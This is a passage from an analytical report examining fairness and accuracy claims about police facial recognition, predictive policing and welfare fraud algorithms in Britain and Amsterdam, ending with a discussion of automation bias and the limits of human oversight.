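The Western Australian force did not break its results down by ethnicity, although CaraComp reports that police linked the first eight false alerts to darker skin, bad lighting and poor reference photographs. The force relies instead on testing by NIST and Britain's National Physical Laboratory, which it says shows "minimal demographic variation in controlled environments". It does not name its algorithm on the page where it makes this claim, so readers cannot look up the algorithm's test results.

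#### Live recognition

The National Physical Laboratory tested the Corsight software in unusually realistic conditions. In the summer of 2022, volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets, 401 in all, walked repeatedly past police cameras among real crowds in London and Cardiff. The testers scanned a badge on each walk, so they knew who had passed and could count the people the software missed. They then ran the recorded video through the software with the volunteers' photographs on the watchlist to measure recall, and without them to measure false positives.

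At a threshold of 55, recall was 89%. This is probably higher than the police should expect, because the weather was sunny and the volunteers were photographed on the same day and told not to look down at their phones. A fugitive's photograph may be years old, and a fugitive who sees a police van can look down.

The laboratory found no statistically significant difference in false positives between ethnic groups at a threshold of 55, and classed the software as equitable. But there were only seven false alerts, even with a watchlist of 180,000, and three people triggered them all: a Black woman, a Black man and an Asian man. The laboratory acknowledges that seven alerts are too few to reveal a difference. At a threshold of 45, which produced 48 false alerts, the false positive rate was 3.5% for Black volunteers and 0.12% for white volunteers. The test gives little reason to think that this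 disparity disappears at 55, though it doesn't prove that it persists.

Science and Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm*, a police summary of the test, reports that the differences were not significant but omits the seven alerts. The laboratory's 2023 test of NEC's software, which the Metropolitan Police use, found no significant difference at the force's settings, and ID Tech Wire concluded from this that "bias was eliminated from the system". A test that finds no significant difference can support that conclusion only if it is large enough to detect any difference that would matter.

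A system can also meet an official standard on average but miss it for a particular group. The College of Policing, which sets professional standards in England and Wales, suggests that live facial recognition should normally raise fewer than one false alert per 1,000 faces. With a watchlist of 18,000 and a threshold of 50, the Corsight software's expected rate is one in 1,900 on average but about one in 375 for Black women, so the laboratory judged those settings not equitable.

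Essex Police said they would set their similarity threshold at 0.6 or above to equalise false positives between groups, but campaigners pointed out that this figure came from the test of NEC's software, according to Biometric Update. Different companies' similarity scores are not on the same scale, so a threshold of 0.6 may be strict on one system and lenient on another.

The force then paused its deployments after a study it had commissioned from Cambridge researchers. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues, 2026) reports the study's finding that a threshold that prevented false matches of Black people made the software miss wanted people of other ethnicities more often. A Black person on the watchlist was therefore more likely to be caught than a white person. The laboratory's report, which Essex Police (2026)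 received three months later, was more reassuring, but it also found higher recall for Black men (94%) than for white men (86%) at a threshold of 55. The difference was not statistically significant in that test, so the two studies conflict less than their headline findings suggest.

#### Searches of the national database

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives group-by-group results for retrospective searches using Cognitec, the software that runs on Britain's Police National Database. The testers used photographs of the same 401 volunteers to search about 180,000 custody images. They ran 3,513 searches with the volunteer's own photograph in the database and 3,914 without it.

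| Group | False positives at 0.70 | False positives at 0.80 | False positives at 0.90 | Recall at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 71.6% | 9.9% | 0% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 26.8% | 0.4% | 0% | 83.0% |
| Asian women | 48.0% | 3.0% | 0% | 96.9% |
| Asian men | 38.6% | 5.3% | 0% | 99.0% |
| White women | 14.9% | 0.1% | 0% | 92.1% |
| White men | 8.4% | 0.0% | 0% | 90.5% |
| All volunteers | 32.6% | 2.7% | 0% | 91.9% |

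The 9.9% figure for Black women is the share of test searches for women not in the database in which the software returned at least one wrong face, at a threshold of 0.80. It doesn't mean that the police misidentify one Black woman in ten. At that threshold, the rate for Black women was almost 100 times the rate for white women. At 0.70 it was only about five times as high, even though the software produced far more false matches for everybody. The threshold a critic quotes should therefore depend on whether the point is the racial disparity or the number of errors.

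The mix of people the police search for also affects how many people from each group wrongly appear on candidate lists. With equal numbers of searches for each group and a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 37% of the top wrong candidates. When the laboratory adjusted the mix of searches to match arrest figures, their share fell to 9%, because the police arrest comparatively few Black women.

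The Home Office described the results in milder terms, giving a figure for true matches but not for false ones. It said that at the setting police use, the software finds a true match in "over 99%" of searches, and that it is more likely to include some groups wrongly "in a limited set of circumstances". In the laboratory's results, the true match rate reaches 99% only at thresholds of 0.80 or lower, where the false positive rate for Black women was at least 9.9%.

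The rates in real searches probably differ from those in the test. The national database holds about a hundred times as many images, which gives the software many more chances to find a lookalike. The volunteers' photographs were also generally clear, unlike much security footage.

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the technology was biased and ordered a higher match threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, because the share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. The chiefs reversed the decision the following month. The Home Office and the chiefs' council later refused to tell the journalists which threshold was in use.

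It isn't clear how many useful leads the police lost under the stricter setting. In the laboratory's test, even a threshold of 0.90 kept 92% of the true matches. If police images were as clear as the volunteers' photographs, then most of the matches that disappeared were false. But a blurred picture of the right person may score much lower, so the officers who complained could have been losing real suspects. The police could find out by checking a sample of old searches in which they later identified the person.

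The police have a reasonable case for retrospective searches. A 2021 upgrade increased correct matches sevenfold, and by November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches. Operators are supposed to look for other evidence before acting on a match. But Wilding and Boffey note that nobody knows how many people the police have questioned after a false match.

The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm that it says "can be used at settings with no significant demographic variation". This was already partly true of the old algorithm. At a threshold of 0.85, its false positive rates did not differ significantly between demographic groups, and it still found 97% of the true matches. A fairer setting does little good if forces object to using it.

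The software was also out of date. Cognitec had released newer versions that performed better for the groups most affected by errors, according to Biometric Update. A good result for a company's newest algorithm is therefore weak evidence about the version a police force has installed.

### Predicting crime

Predictive policing software makes forecasts instead of recognising people, so claims about its accuracy are of a different kind. Some products forecast where crime will happen so that the police can patrol there. One of the best known, PredPol (later renamed Geolitica), divided a town into small areas and predicted which kinds of crime would occur in each.

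In 2023 journalists at The Markup, an American news organisation, checked 23,631 predictions that the company had made for Plainfield, New Jersey, in 2018. They used predictions for places that officers were not patrolling, so it would be hard to argue that patrols had prevented the predicted crimes. Fewer than 100 of the predictions, or less than half a percent, matched a crime of the predicted type that was later reported to the police.

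The result is bad, but it should be compared with a baseline. Crimes such as robbery are rare in any one small area on any one day, so random guesses would nearly always be wrong too. If random guesses had been right 0.1% of the time, the software would have been right about four times as often, but would still have sent officers to the wrong place more than 99 times in 100. It would be fairer to compare the software with a map of the places that had the most crime in previous years, which costs a police department almost nothing.

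Police records are also incomplete, so some predictions that look wrong may have been right. But even if people had reported only one crime in four, fewer than 2% of the Plainfield predictions would have been correct.

For offences that officers mostly discover themselves, inaccurate software can appear accurate when it is tested against police records. Two neighbourhoods might each have 1,000 drug offences, but if the police patrol one more heavily, they might record 200 offences there and only 50 in the other. Software trained on these records will predict four times as much drug crime in the first neighbourhood. If the police keep patrolling it more heavily, the next year's records will seem to confirm the prediction, even though both neighbourhoods have the same amount of drug crime. If they send even more officers there, the apparent difference will grow. Researchers call this a feedback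 loop, and a test against recorded crime cannot detect it.

Other tools forecast which people will offend again. Jorgensen and colleagues say that the best of these are nearly 70% accurate at predicting whether somebody will be rearrested within a fixed period, such as a year. This figure means little without the base rate. If 30% of a group are rearrested, a program that never predicts rearrest is 70% accurate. Rearrest is also a doubtful measure of reoffending, because some people who offend are much more likely to be arrested than others.

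An accurate forecast helps only if the police can do something useful with it. According to Jorgensen and colleagues, some tools that predict crime locations may improve forecasts, but evaluations have not shown that these tools prevent crime. They are more optimistic about using hospital and ambulance records alongside police data to identify places where violence persists for years.

### Whether the public benefits

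Jorgensen and colleagues invited 30 people to a workshop in Britain to judge 13 uses of AI in policing. Half were from the police, 11 represented communities and four were academics. They worked in small groups and could rate each use as low, medium or unacceptable risk. All four groups that rated the prediction of reoffending called it unacceptable and objected to the idea itself. Most groups would accept live face recognition for serious crimes, though not for minor ones such as cannabis use, and they wanted checks for bias in both the watchlist and the software.

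Jorgensen and colleagues write that there are "very few, if any, clear examples" of police AI delivering genuine, measurable public benefit. The workshop didn't test this claim, which they offer as their own reading of the evidence. One of them was a contractor for the Metropolitan Police, so the claim is hard to dismiss as hostility to the police. A defender of police AI could fairly object that finding a dangerous fugitive clearly benefits the people the fugitive would have hurt.

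An arrest count doesn't measure how much harm the arrests prevented, or what else the police could have done with the money. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition cost, false alerts for Wales police falling over time* reports that South Wales Police spent more than £3.5 million on face recognition over seven years, and that it led to 93 arrests. That is about £38,000 for each arrest. Whether this is good value depends on whether the people arrested were murderers or shoplifters, and we can't learn that from a lower false alert rate.

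Jorgensen and colleagues also warn that police forces and suppliers would be misusing the paper if they cited it as support for adopting a technology or as evidence that they had consulted the public. They say this because their participants were mostly open to police AI, but only under certain conditions, and few came from communities that refuse to work with the police at all.

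## Fairness claims in welfare fraud detection

Welfare agencies that use software to detect fraud have a particular reason to claim it is fair. In 2019 it emerged that the Dutch government had used an algorithm to build risk profiles of parents claiming childcare benefits, and that officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The scandal pushed some families into poverty and brought down the government in 2021, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by journalists from three news organisations.

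Officials elsewhere now try to show that their systems treat different groups equally, but they can mean several things by that.

### Three kinds of equality

An agency might flag the same share of every group, so that everybody faces the same scrutiny. It might equalise false positive rates, so that an honest person is equally likely to be flagged in any group. Or it might equalise positive predictive values, so that a flag is equally good evidence of fraud in any group. These aims are all reasonable, but if fraud is more common in one group than in another, a system that makes mistakes cannot achieve all of them at once.

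Suppose 1,000 people apply for a benefit in the north of a city and 1,000 in the south, and 200 of the northern applications and 100 of the southern ones are fraudulent. The agency's software flags 240 northern applications, 160 of them correctly. The agency can set a different flagging threshold for the south, and each southern row in this table of invented figures uses one that matches the north on one measure.

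| | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share flagged | False positive rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 160 | 80 | 24% | 10% | 67% |
| South, same share flagged | 85 | 155 | 24% | 17% | 35% |
| South, same false positive rate | 80 | 90 | 17% | 10% | 47% |
| South, same positive predictive value | 70 | 35 | 10.5% | 4% | 67% |

If the agency flags the same share of northerners and southerners, honest southerners are much more likely to be flagged than honest northerners. If it makes a flag equally reliable in both regions, honest northerners are about two and a half times as likely to be flagged as honest southerners. A press officer could truthfully call any of the three southern settings fair by one measure, even though a critic could show that it is unfair by another.

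A cleverer threshold would not help. Write *F* for the share of a group that the system flags, *v* for its positive predictive value and *b* for the base rate. The system wrongly flags a share *F*(1 − *v*) of the group, and the honest members make up a share 1 − *b*, so

false positive rate = *F*(1 − *v*) / (1 − *b*).

If *F* and *v* are the same in both groups but *b* is not, the false positive rates must differ, unless the system flags nobody or makes no false accusations. In the example, the south could not match the north on both *F* and *v*, because that would require 160 correct flags and the south has only 100 frauds.

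The agency could match the false positive rates and the positive predictive values of the north and south if it gave up flagging equal shares of each. But its detection rate for fraud in the north would then have to be less than half its rate in the south, and taxpayers might reasonably object.

A claim that a system is fair is incomplete until the agency says which measure of fairness it used. The calculation also assumes that the base rates of fraud are known, but agencies estimate them from past investigations, which, like police records, are skewed toward the places where investigators looked harder.

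### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried harder than most governments to build a fair system, and it gave journalists the model and the data to check whether it had succeeded. When someone applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the application to investigators, who may ask for bank records or visit the applicant's home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser, told the journalists that in such cases the city may have "wrongly harassed people".

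In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, software that would eventually take over the caseworker's job of choosing whom to investigate. Officials hoped to investigate fewer people while finding a larger proportion of the applications with errors. They projected savings of €2.4 million a year and expected to keep up to 125 people from facing debt collection.

The developers chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that calculates how much each feature of an application contributes to the risk score and then adds up those amounts, so that staff can see what raised a particular score. Smart Check used 15 features, including the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid details such as postcodes that can stand in for ethnicity.

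Amsterdam trained its welfare fraud model on the outcomes of 3,400 past investigations. Sennay Ghebreab, who runs an AI laboratory at the University of Amsterdam that the city consulted, warned that such records contain past biases. If caseworkers had made more mistakes about one ethnic group, the model could learn to associate that group with fraud.

#### Testing and approval

The city set out to spread wrongful investigations evenly across groups, which is close to equalising false positive rates. The model fell far short of this goal in its first test, in May 2022. Applicants with non-Western nationalities were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as Western applicants, and men were 14% more likely than women, although the model used neither nationality nor gender as an input.

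The city also measured the bias of its own caseworkers, which agencies rarely do before they replace people with software. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women, the opposite of the model's bias.

To correct the model, the developers gave less weight in its training data to the records of non-Western applicants who had made serious errors, and more weight to the records of Western applicants. If 40 of those non-Western applicants' records each count for half, the software fits the model as though there were 20, and the features those applicants share add less to the risk score. The reweighted model wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants at equal rates, which the journalists' analysis confirmed. In internal tests, it was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

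The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives, opposed it. The council had persuaded the city to drop several variables, including age, but in March 2022 it wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". It added that using an algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

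The low base rate weakens the case for the software. At a base rate of 3%, a system with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% would be wrong about 64% of the people it flagged. But the city also used Smart Check to look for serious errors, which are more common than deliberate fraud. The council's complaint about rights is separate, because the city could not have resolved it by equalising error rates.

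Hans de Zwart, a digital rights campaigner who advised the city informally, thought the reweighting might merely move the bias. A model could wrongly flag 10% of Dutch applicants and 10% of migrants, and so pass the city's test, while wrongly flagging 5% of migrant men and 15% of migrant women. If the city fixed that, migrant women in certain neighbourhoods might still be wrongly flagged more often. Testers can check some of these combinations, but each additional characteristic leaves fewer people in each group, eventually too few to measure error rates reliably.

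#### The pilot

In the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications, and a person also reviewed each one. Smart Check flagged more applicants than caseworkers did, although the city had designed it to flag fewer, and it was no better at identifying applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also changed direction, and the model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women, as the caseworkers had been. The journalists found that it was also more likely to wrongly flag people with children, which the city had not checked.

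Nobody has established why the model did so much worse in use. The training data may be part of the explanation, since they came only from people the city had already chosen to investigate, while the pilot also covered ordinary applicants. The reweighting may have overcorrected. Chance could also have contributed, because 1,600 applications yield only a limited number of wrong flags to compare between groups. Whichever explanation is right, the earlier fairness result gave the city very little information about what would happen to real applicants.

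*Researchworthiness*, the Municipality of Amsterdam's entry for Smart Check in the Dutch register of public algorithms, still contains the earlier claims that the model "treats different groups more equally than it does now" on almost all sensitive characteristics and judges applications "better than a staff member". The city last edited the entry in September 2025, about two years after the pilot had contradicted the claim about staff. The entry marks the tool as out of use, but its list of advantages does not explain why the city gave it up.

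#### Going back to the caseworkers

The project's manager, Paul de Koning, wanted about 12 more months to improve the model, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". By then the city had spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

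Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, objected that the city was returning to a process its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold software to a higher standard than officials, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but had postponed it several times by 2025.

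Berkers and Chen are right that stopping the software did nothing for the people whom caseworkers wrongly flag, but relying on caseworkers was still the better choice. In the pilot, the model was no more accurate than the caseworkers and had a similar bias, and because it flagged more people, it would probably have led to more wrongful investigations.

The argument for further testing is stronger. The city could have kept scoring applications without acting on the scores, which would have harmed nobody. But it would have learned whether the scores were right only for applications that caseworkers also chose to investigate. To check the others, it would have had to investigate some of those applicants, including people whom only the model had flagged.

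Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, said the council had always considered the existing process discriminatory too.

### The Universal Credit advances model

The DWP's model for Universal Credit advances does a similar job for a much larger population, scoring almost a million requests a year according to Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*. The department reviewed the model's referrals to staff over the year to March 2025 and found "minimal concerns of discrimination, unfair treatment or detrimental impact on legitimate claimants". In the same assessment, it acknowledged that for some age groups the model "is not working as effectively as we would expect".

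DWP published only ratios between groups, not the share of requests that the model refers or the share of referrals that are correct. The model referred non-UK nationals at 2.27 times the rate of UK nationals. The ratio for correct referrals was 0.97, meaning that staff upheld the model's referrals almost equally often for both groups.

#### Calculating wrongful referrals

Neither ratio gives the risk of a wrongful referral, which is what an honest claimant would want to know. It is possible to combine them. Suppose the model refers a share *q* of the comparison group's requests and that a share *p* of those referrals are correct. Then it wrongly refers *q*(1 − *p*) of the comparison group's requests. If another group's referral rate is *R* times as high, and its referrals are correct *k* times as often, the model wrongly refers *Rq*(1 − *kp*) of that group's requests. Dividing one by the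 other removes *q*:

relative rate of wrongful referral = *R*(1 − *kp*) / (1 − *p*).

The department has not published *p*, so the table uses three assumed values. It compares other age groups with claimants aged 35 to 44, couples with single claimants, and people who reported an illness with those who did not.

| Group | Referred (*R*) | Correct (*k*) | Wrongly referred if *p* = 0.1 | If *p* = 0.3 | If *p* = 0.5 |
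|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | 1.67 | 1.21 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Aged 45–54 | 1.35 | 0.86 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Aged 55–65 | 2.80 | 0.58 | 2.9 | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| Non-UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Couples | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Reported an illness | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

If 30% of the comparison group's referrals are correct, the model wrongly refers non-UK nationals about 2.3 times as often as UK nationals, and people aged 55 to 65 about 3.3 times as often as people aged 35 to 44. The result for non-UK nationals hardly depends on the 30% assumption, because their referrals are correct about as often as everyone else's.

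The results for non-UK nationals show how fairness measures can conflict. The model is fair to them if fairness means equal positive predictive values, but not if it means equal scrutiny or an equal risk of wrongful referral. A defender could add that the share of requests that the model referred and staff then refused was about 2.2 times as high for non-UK nationals as for UK nationals. People aged 55 to 65 have a stronger complaint, since the model refers them more often and is also wrong about them more often.

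#### What the department counted as a good result

In its own test, the department compared each group's referral rate and rate of correct referrals with those of the comparison group. If both rates were higher or both were lower, it treated this as a sign of a "good" outcome.

This test is too easy to pass. Couples passed it because the model referred them slightly less often than single people and was correct much less often when it did. If *p* is 0.3, about 93% of the couples' referrals were wrong, compared with 70% of the single people's. Once *p* is above about 0.21, a couple's request is more likely to lead to a wrongful referral than a single person's. The department rated this outcome "good" because the two ratios point in the same direction, regardless of how far apart they are.

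The tables also count a referral as correct whenever an official refused to pay, even if the official wrongly turned down an honest person. If officials tend to refuse foreigners whose documents are unfamiliar, for example, the figure of 0.97 would make the model look fairer than it is. The department mixes in other requests and does not tell staff which ones the model picked. That should stop them from refusing a request merely because the software flagged it, but it does not address prejudices they already have.

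For claimants aged 55 to 65, referrals were correct little more than half as often as for the comparison group. The department reasonably points out that fraudsters lie about their circumstances, so a high fraud rate among requests from supposed 60-year-olds may have nothing to do with real 60-year-olds. But that would explain a high referral rate only if the referrals were correct.

The assessment covers only one of the nine legally protected characteristics, age. The department warns that its figures for couples and illness cannot stand in for marriage and disability. It also could not test combinations of characteristics, so de Zwart's worry about migrant women would apply here too. An earlier internal analysis had also reported differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* quotes the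 department's conclusion at the time as "no immediate concerns of unfair treatment".

#### The department's defence

The DWP does have a fraud problem. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) gives the department's estimate that fraud accounted for 6.8% of Universal Credit spending in 2025–26, down from 8.0% the year before. Claimants once had to attend an appointment in person before receiving an advance, so the model and the department's other checks also spare many honest people a trip.

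The main evidence for the model is that its referrals are 2.9 times as likely to be fraudulent as requests in a random sample. The department says it draws this sample from low-risk and high-risk requests "in equal proportions". If that meant half of each, the fraud rate in the sample would be at least half the rate among the model's referrals, so the ratio could not exceed 2. Presumably the department takes the same fraction of each group, which would make the sample representative of all requests.

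A ratio of 2.9 is not enough to calculate what share of the model's referrals are correct, because that share also depends on how common fraud is. If 1% of requests are fraudulent, about 3% of referrals are correct. If 20% are fraudulent, 58% of referrals are correct. The ratio does show how much fraud the model finds for a given amount of checking. If it refers 2% of requests, it finds about 6% of the fraud.

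The department withholds the share of claimants the model referred, but judging from the tables, it may not be far from 2%. The referral rate for claimants aged 66 and over was 49.24 times the rate for those aged 35 to 44. No group's rate can be more than 100%, so the rate for the younger group can't have been more than about 2%, and for people aged 55 to 65 it can't have been more than about 6%. The oldest group made up only 0.1% of the data, so the department rightly advises caution about that group's result. But most people in every other group were never referred by the model.

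The department could have used these figures to make a better defence than the one it published. Random checks would treat every group alike, but the department would need 2.9 times as many to find the same amount of fraud, so everyone would face checks at 2.9 times the model's current average rate. People aged 55 to 65 now face checks at no more than 2.8 times that average, because the model refers no age group less often than the comparison group. Even they would therefore face slightly more checks under random selection. Only claimants aged 66 and over might be better off.

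This defence is weak because the department has other choices. It could improve the model, apply a higher threshold to older claimants, or accept finding less fraud. The last option would cost little. DWP told MPs that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, by identifying about 7,000 requests that staff then refused. In the fairness assessment, the department said the model had "contributed to more than halving" the problem, but most of that fall came from other measures. According to Civil Service World, the department did not say, when asked, whether the model had saved more than it cost.

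If 30% of referrals were correct, those 7,000 refusals came from about 23,000 referrals, and staff then approved the other 16,000 or so people. The department would have saved at most about £300 for each person it wrongly referred. It says the median delay for these people was one day. Many taxpayers would think the savings justified that delay, and perhaps many claimants would too.

However, some people may still have waited weeks even though the median was one day. The figure also leaves out anyone whom staff wrongly refused, since the department measured delays only for people it paid. The people wrongly refused suffer the most from a mistaken referral, and their number depends on how well staff do the job that the department calls "the ultimate safeguard".

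In August 2026 the IMA concluded that the model's use of personal data did not put European citizens with rights under the Brexit agreements at increased risk of disadvantage. That could be true despite the disparity the table shows for non-UK nationals, because many of them come from outside Europe. But the IMA relied partly on the assurance that the model does not use nationality as a risk factor, and Amsterdam's first model was biased by nationality even though it did not use it.

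#### Retraining

The department promised in July 2025 to retrain the model to reduce the disparities by age and nationality. In its public record of the tool, published that December, DWP describes retraining as the normal response when "a fairness assessment identifies statistical disparities". In April 2026, Civil Service World was still expecting details of the changes in a forthcoming "effectiveness assessment". The Public Accounts Committee's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), dated 10 July and published in September, is about that assessment.

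Retraining may not help every group. The department says it doesn't know whether anyone can build an effective fraud model in which the referral and correctness ratios always match. Amsterdam's reweighted model passed the test that the original had failed and then proved biased in the other direction, which is a reason to check a retrained model on live requests. For the British model, the important check is whether the ratios of 2.80 and 0.58 for people aged 55 to 65 have both moved closer to 1. If only the referral ratio has fallen, fewer older people will face a check, but a flag will still be weaker evidence against them than against anyone younger.

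De Zwart asked why Amsterdam did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied for it. In Britain, people who already claim benefits also miss out. The DWP estimates that they missed out on £3.7 billion in 2025–26 through their own mistakes, equal to more than half of the £6.8 billion it lost to fraud. Software that looked for these people would also make mistakes, and more in some groups than in others, but a false positive would only lead to an unnecessary offer of help.

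## The claim that a human makes the decision

The claim that a human makes the decision is probably the most common justification for harmful uses of AI. The DWP calls its staff the ultimate safeguard. When criticised, police forces say that an officer checks every match, armies say that a commander approves every strike, platforms say that moderators handle the difficult posts, and AI companies say that somebody stays "in the loop".

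The claim that a human makes the decision is attractive because it seems to work at any error rate. If a critic shows that the software is wrong about a third of the people it flags, the agency can answer that a person will catch those mistakes. The promise is easy to make because the staff who used to make the decisions are often still there. European data protection law also gives agencies a reason to add a person, because it restricts decisions based solely on automated processing.

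A good reviewer can make the alerts much more reliable. In the invented crowd of a million passers-by, the software raised 256 alerts, 167 of them false. A reviewer who rejected 150 of the false alerts and four of the correct ones would raise the positive predictive value from 35% to 83%. A reviewer who approved everything would leave it at 35%. In both cases, the police could truthfully say that a person checks every alert.

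### What a reviewer needs

The twenty-second checks reported in Gaza give reviewers very little time. British police searching old footage are under much less time pressure. According to CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), they ran 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match. Spending 20 minutes on each of those roughly 216,000 results would occupy about 45 full-time staff, or around one for each force in England and Wales. Following up the matches takes longer, but the number of searches is a poor excuse for a careless first check.

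Reviewers also need information that the software did not use. An officer who has only the two photographs will usually see a resemblance, because the software searched millions of pictures for the closest matches. Checking the suspect's height or the location of a phone is a much better test.

Some reviewers lack the skill that the review requires. In 2015 the psychologist David White and colleagues tested people on a system that screens passport applications for identity fraud. The software proposes a list of similar faces, and a person looks for a match. Students made errors on more than half of the adult faces, and passport officers who used the system every day did no better. Specialist facial examiners outperformed both groups by 20 percentage points, so people can have the skill, but practice alone does not seem to produce it.

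A skilled reviewer still needs the authority to refuse. An official who approves a bad flag can blame the computer, but one who rejects a good flag takes the blame alone. Managers who want honest refusals have to protect the people who make them. They also have to record refusals, or nobody can check later whether reviewers ever made any.

### Automation bias

Even reviewers with all of these advantages may defer to the machine, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked students to monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit. Some had a computerised aid that usually told them when something needed attention. When the aid missed an event, these students responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges. When the aid recommended something that the gauges showed to be wrong, students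 followed it about 65% of the time.

Students in a simulator have little at stake, but professionals show similar behaviour. In 2025 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published an experiment with 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination.

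Training people to use AI doesn't guarantee that they will catch its errors either. In another 2025 trial, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave diagnostic advice from a language model to 44 doctors trained in the use of AI. Doctors who received sound advice scored 85% on average, and those who received advice with errors planted in half of the cases scored 73%. The trial had no group without advice, so we can't tell whether the doctors would have done better alone.

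John Howard, Laura Rabbitt and Yevgeniy Sirotin reported an experiment in 2020 in which volunteers rated the similarity of pairs of faces, some already labelled as the same person or as different people. The labels did not make the volunteers worse at telling matching pairs from non-matching ones, but they changed how much resemblance the volunteers required before calling two faces a match. The problem in face matching may therefore not be laziness, and telling reviewers to concentrate harder would not obviously fix it.

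The labels had the same effect whether the volunteers thought they came from a computer or a person. Similarly, in three Dutch experiments published in 2023, the last of them with 1,345 civil servants, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found that participants followed an algorithm's advice no more readily than the same advice from a human expert. Some of what people call automation bias may therefore be ordinary deference to advice. This is a problem for agencies that add a second reviewer, because a colleague who sees the first reviewer's conclusion may defer to that too.

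### Reviewers who catch errors

The best evidence for human review comes from a technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who answer the child-abuse hotline see a risk score for each family. The fault caused the system to display wrong scores for some calls, and nobody noticed at the time. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova later worked out the correct scores and reported in a 2020 paper that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval.

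These workers had information of their own because they had heard the caller's allegations and could look up the family's records. They were also officials making real decisions, so the result is more relevant than those of most laboratory studies, though it does not show that they caught every bad score.

People can make face recognition more accurate too. In a 2018 study, Jonathon Phillips and colleagues combined forensic examiners' ratings of pairs of faces with those of an algorithm. Combining one examiner's ratings with the best algorithm's was more accurate than using the algorithm alone or combining two examiners' ratings. The examiners made their ratings without seeing the algorithm's answer, so it could not influence them. In most police procedures, the operator sees the software's candidates first.

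Live cameras allow a different kind of check, because an officer can talk to the person. According to CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Technology and False Arrest* (2026), a person reviewed each alert in the Western Australian trial, but officers still approached all nine people whom the software wrongly flagged. The reviewers apparently missed the mistakes on screen, and officers discovered them by talking to the people in the street. After a retrospective search, officers may not meet the suspect until they arrive to make the arrest, so they cannot correct a mistake as quickly.

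### Green's argument against relying on oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the public policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require officials to keep their discretion, and others require the human contribution to be "meaningful". Green argued that all of them depend on people judging how good an algorithm's advice is and correcting it when it is wrong, which the evidence suggests they mostly can't do.

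If that is right, requiring oversight can make things worse. An agency that wants to use a tool critics consider inaccurate or unjust can promise that officials will have the final say. The promise makes the tool acceptable to lawmakers and the public but does not fix its faults. When the tool harms somebody, the official who approved its output is the obvious person to blame, and the executives who bought it and the company that sold it attract less attention. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

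Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show by experiment that their form of oversight works, before the public and its representatives approve the algorithm.

One reply is that Green asks too much of reviewers. A reviewer who catches only half of the false alerts still halves the number of people whom the police wrongly stop, and the example of the Allegheny staff suggests that some reviewers can catch a tool's errors. This reply is good if nothing else changes, but an agency that trusts its reviewers may accept a worse tool or a lower threshold. If the number of false alerts triples and reviewers catch half of them, the police will wrongly stop 50% more people than they would with the original number of false alerts and no review.

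The legal scholar Johann Laux offered a more constructive reply in 2023. He accepted that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives, and argued that institutions should be designed to distrust them, for example by having them decide in groups and having others check their work. His reply is more a list of things an agency could test than a rebuttal of Green. Green's argument shows that an agency should have to prove that its human review works, which few agencies have tried to do. It doesn't show that such review must fail, and Green doesn't recommend removing people from decisions.

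### Searches by British police

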